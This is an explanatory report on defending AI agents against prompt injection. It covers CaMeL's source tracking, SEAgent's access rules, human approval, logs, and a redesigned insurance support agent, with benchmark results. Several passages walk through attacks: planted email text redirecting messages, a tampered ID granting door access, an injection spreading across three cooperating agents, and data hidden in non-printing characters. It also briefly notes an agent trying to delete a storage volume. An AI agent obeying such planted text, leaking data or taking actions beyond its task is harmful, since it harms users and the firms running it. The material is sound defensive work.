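Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the design with two models. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found a weakness in it and published a stronger version, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

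1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a name, so the planning model never reads it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined reading model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
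4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks the address against a security policy. It sends the message if the address is one the user already trusts, and otherwise it can ask the user.

In Willison's original design, planted text could make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the message would go there. CaMeL can catch this because it tracks sources through every step. If the program computes z from x and y, then

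sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

so an untrusted value stays untrusted after the program has summarised it or combined it with something else.

CaMeL's designers, as quoted by Willison, wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise says that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. A later test, *AutoDojo* (2026), supports the claim about attacks more clearly than the claim about ordinary tasks. In three of AgentDojo's workplaces, an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2 percent of ordinary tasks, and fixed attacks on it succeeded 50.4 percent of the time. With CaMeL or DRIFT, another defence that works outside the model, attacks succeeded between 0 and 6.4 percent of the time across several models. Agents using these defences completed between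 26.3 and 66.7 percent of ordinary tasks, so the two defences were far more practical with some models than with others.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's substantial overhead to writing the program, interpreting it, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the reading model.

### What CaMeL's guarantee excludes

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates CaMeL's protection into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which limits the agent to a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new one. The second is a set of policies on what data each tool may receive, and its protection depends on how well those policies are written.

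*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a sound plan by tampering with the data it uses. A homeowner asked an agent to let in his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the front door. But an attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID for the guest, so the door system gave the attacker access.

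This is a single demonstration without a success rate. CaMeL tracks where data comes from, so a policy could require the ID to come from a trusted source. But the daughter's real ID arrived in the same message, so that policy would have kept her out too. The agent would have needed to look up the ID elsewhere or ask the homeowner.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL, without data policies, and asked the coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. A second agent fetched the details from a database that contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. Neither agent changed its plan, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's planning model read the planted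 instruction and included an email to the attacker in its plan.

The researchers' remedy was to send trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels between agents. They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

The separate channels made agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. Protecting each agent individually did almost as well on average, so a company that looked only at the average could miss the attack on the three agents.

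Copying only part of CaMeL may bring little benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that checked shell commands, the typed instructions an agent gives a computer, and found that attacks succeeded about as often as without it. This version didn't include CaMeL's full interpreter, so the result applies only to that adaptation.

CaMeL also doesn't stop harmful requests from the user, and it can't ensure that a summary is true. Its designers acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection and that people must write and update its policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python has features that make information flow hard to verify, and recommends using a language designed for security instead.

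### Mandatory access control

Ji and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules determines what each program may do. They define privilege escalation broadly, as any agent action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, which covers most of what other researchers call privilege abuse. Software can't identify that minimum in advance, so SEAgent relies on rules about how information flows.

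SEAgent records how information moves among tools, agents and document collections during a task, and checks that path against its rules before each tool call. The rules rely on labels that people assign beforehand to each tool, agent and collection, such as how sensitive it is and whether its content is trustworthy. One rule blocks a call that would change something important if the path began with unchecked outside content. Another stops an agent from using the email tool after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

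The AgentDojo results were as follows. IsolateGPT is an earlier defence that gives each tool its own model and has another model plan the work:

| Workplace | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 51.39% | 2.08% | 0% |
| Slack | 84.13% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel agency | 10.42% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Office | 26.46% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

IsolateGPT did much worse in another test, where planted text reached its planning model through retrieved documents. Attacks on it succeeded 43 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the type of harm, while none succeeded against SEAgent.

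Strict rules predictably stopped these attacks, but a company also needs to know how much ordinary work they block. On API-Bank, a separate set of tasks, SEAgent was about as accurate as an undefended agent and raised only two false alarms. But Ji and colleagues didn't measure this on AgentDojo, and they ran their test of usefulness with several agents without the rules. If Harrow labelled its claims search as highly sensitive and personal, the email rule would stop the support agent from answering any customer whose file it had opened.

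Ji and colleagues also assume that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents don't exceed their task unless an attacker prompts them to. The rules might stop some malfunctions anyway, but the results don't show how many.

### Human approval and logs

A person who reviews an action before it happens can catch a mistake that no rule anticipated. At PocketOS, for example, an approver might well have asked why an agent with a login problem was trying to delete a storage volume. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Its examples of such actions include system resets and deleting critical records.

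People who approve an agent's actions can judge only what they can see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in non-printing characters, so even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with the draft. OpenAI adds that even if a person must approve each message, the agent may leak sensitive data it has already read by another route.

People who approve an agent's actions also get tired. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and CaMeL's designers list user fatigue among its problems. These warnings rest on argument and general experience rather than measurements of people approving agents' actions. To illustrate the effect of fatigue, Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack when he was tired from jet lag.

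Even so, a small loss of attention could matter a lot. Suppose Harrow's staff review 400 refunds a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, which is about one every five days. If tiredness cut their chance of noticing a fraud from 90 to 50 percent, five times as many would get through. Harrow would do better to have code settle the routine cases and ask staff about perhaps 20 unusual ones a day.

Frequent requests for approval also slow the work. When *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that change as they proceed, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and completed far fewer tasks. SEAgent's approval prompt lets the user always allow the same pattern, which saves time, but a careless click can create a permanent exception.

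Logs help only after an action has happened. Harrow might recover a false refund of £150, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical report to a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents' logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. It recommends software that detects unusual behaviour and can pause the agent. Harrow's software could stop any session that tries to open a second customer's file. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and any request to delete them should require a person's approval.

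### Harrow's support agent, rebuilt

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their action-selector and context-minimisation designs to a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. Harrow can combine similar ideas with the other safeguards:

1. The harness checks that an email really came from an address on a policyholder's file. It starts a new session with a credential that opens only that file and expires after ten minutes.
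2. A reading model without tools turns the email into a short form, with a type of request from a fixed list and the month it concerns. Code rejects anything else and passes the email to staff.
3. Ordinary code follows a prepared plan for that type of request.
4. For a refund, the payment software checks Harrow's ledger and calculates the amount itself. It pays only the account the money came from and marks the ledger entry so that nobody can refund it twice. An employee approves anything above £100.
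5. Code fills in a prepared reply, without outside links or images, and sends it to the address on file.

When the customer writes that Harrow took her May premium of £64 twice, the reading model enters "duplicate payment" and "May" on the form. The payment software finds both payments and returns £64. If her email also contains a planted instruction to send £150 to somebody else, the form has no field for it.

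| Change | Risks it reduces | Work the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for the sender's file only | data leakage, privilege abuse | help a widow whose late husband held the policy |
| Reading model without tools | harm from prompt injection | follow up a detail that doesn't fit the form |
| Prepared plans | harm from prompt injection, privilege abuse, malfunction | work out how to handle an unusual request |
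| Ledger check and one refund per entry | privilege abuse, malfunction | pay a refund as a gesture of goodwill |
| Prepared replies to the address on file | data leakage, malfunction | explain a decision in its own words |
| Approval above £100 | privilege abuse, malfunction | pay a larger refund at once |

The new design would also have prevented two of the earlier malfunctions. The agent can't confuse customers with the same surname, because the harness finds the file by email address. A late payment confirmation can't cause a second refund, because the first refund has already marked the ledger entry. But an employee can still misuse his own access to the archive to look up a neighbour's claim.

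None of this makes the reading model harder to mislead. An attacker can still get it to choose the wrong request type, and an honest email can confuse it too. The result might be an irrelevant reply or an urgent complaint that waits in the wrong queue. Someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox can read whatever the agent sends to that customer. The customer's file may include a fraud investigator's notes, which she isn't entitled to see, so the code has to exclude them. A mistake in the refund code could affect every customer until someone notices.

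This system is hardly an agent any more by the usual definition, because the model sorts emails and code chooses the actions. If 900 of the 2,000 daily emails didn't fit the form and each took an employee four minutes, Harrow would need 60 hours of staff time a day to answer them. This staff time is the main cost of the safeguards, and Harrow would have to compare it with the losses they prevent.

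### Low-risk tasks or broad access

Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance confines agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and rules out broad or unrestricted access. The US agency CISA (2026) repeated the point about access when it announced the guidance on 1 May. The guidance also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, such as dropping a process that has little value. It advises organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

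The argument for broader access is that much of a company's useful work involves sensitive information. For example, an agent needs to open claims files to answer questions about claims. OpenAI expects agents to take on increasingly complex roles across business systems, and argues for controlling what they can do in each task. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells agents, but it usefully measures risk by the harm that remains possible after controls are in place. By that measure, Harrow's rebuilt system carries much less risk than the original, although both handle medical information.

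The Five Eyes guidance isn't entirely consistent with a ban on sensitive tasks. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, and it describes how to expand an agent's access in stages. These measures would have little purpose if agents did only low-risk work. It makes more sense to treat the advice against sensitive tasks as a starting point, and a company should depart from it only where it can enforce limits and show that they work.

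The case for caution is much stronger for general-purpose agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. More flexible controls can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *INFUSE*, a privilege-control system called Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which this was measured, though again only in the study's own adaptation of the system.

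Some tasks need broad access but may not need every other ability. To find out why storm claims are slower this year, an agent might have to read thousands of files. Harrow could allow this if the agent could not change records or contact anyone outside the company, and if its report went only to a manager entitled to see those files. The agent could still make mistakes or be misled by a sentence planted in one file, so the manager would need to check the report's main findings against the records.

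An agent that reads garages' emails, opens claims files and agrees repair prices overnight needs all three properties in Meta's rule, and nobody is awake to approve its actions. Meta concedes that some such background work will be difficult to fit into its rule. Harrow could have the agent prepare offers for an employee to approve in the morning, though this would be slower. If Harrow let the agent commit money unattended, it would need to set a fixed price range for each type of repair and cap the nightly total at an amount it could afford to lose.
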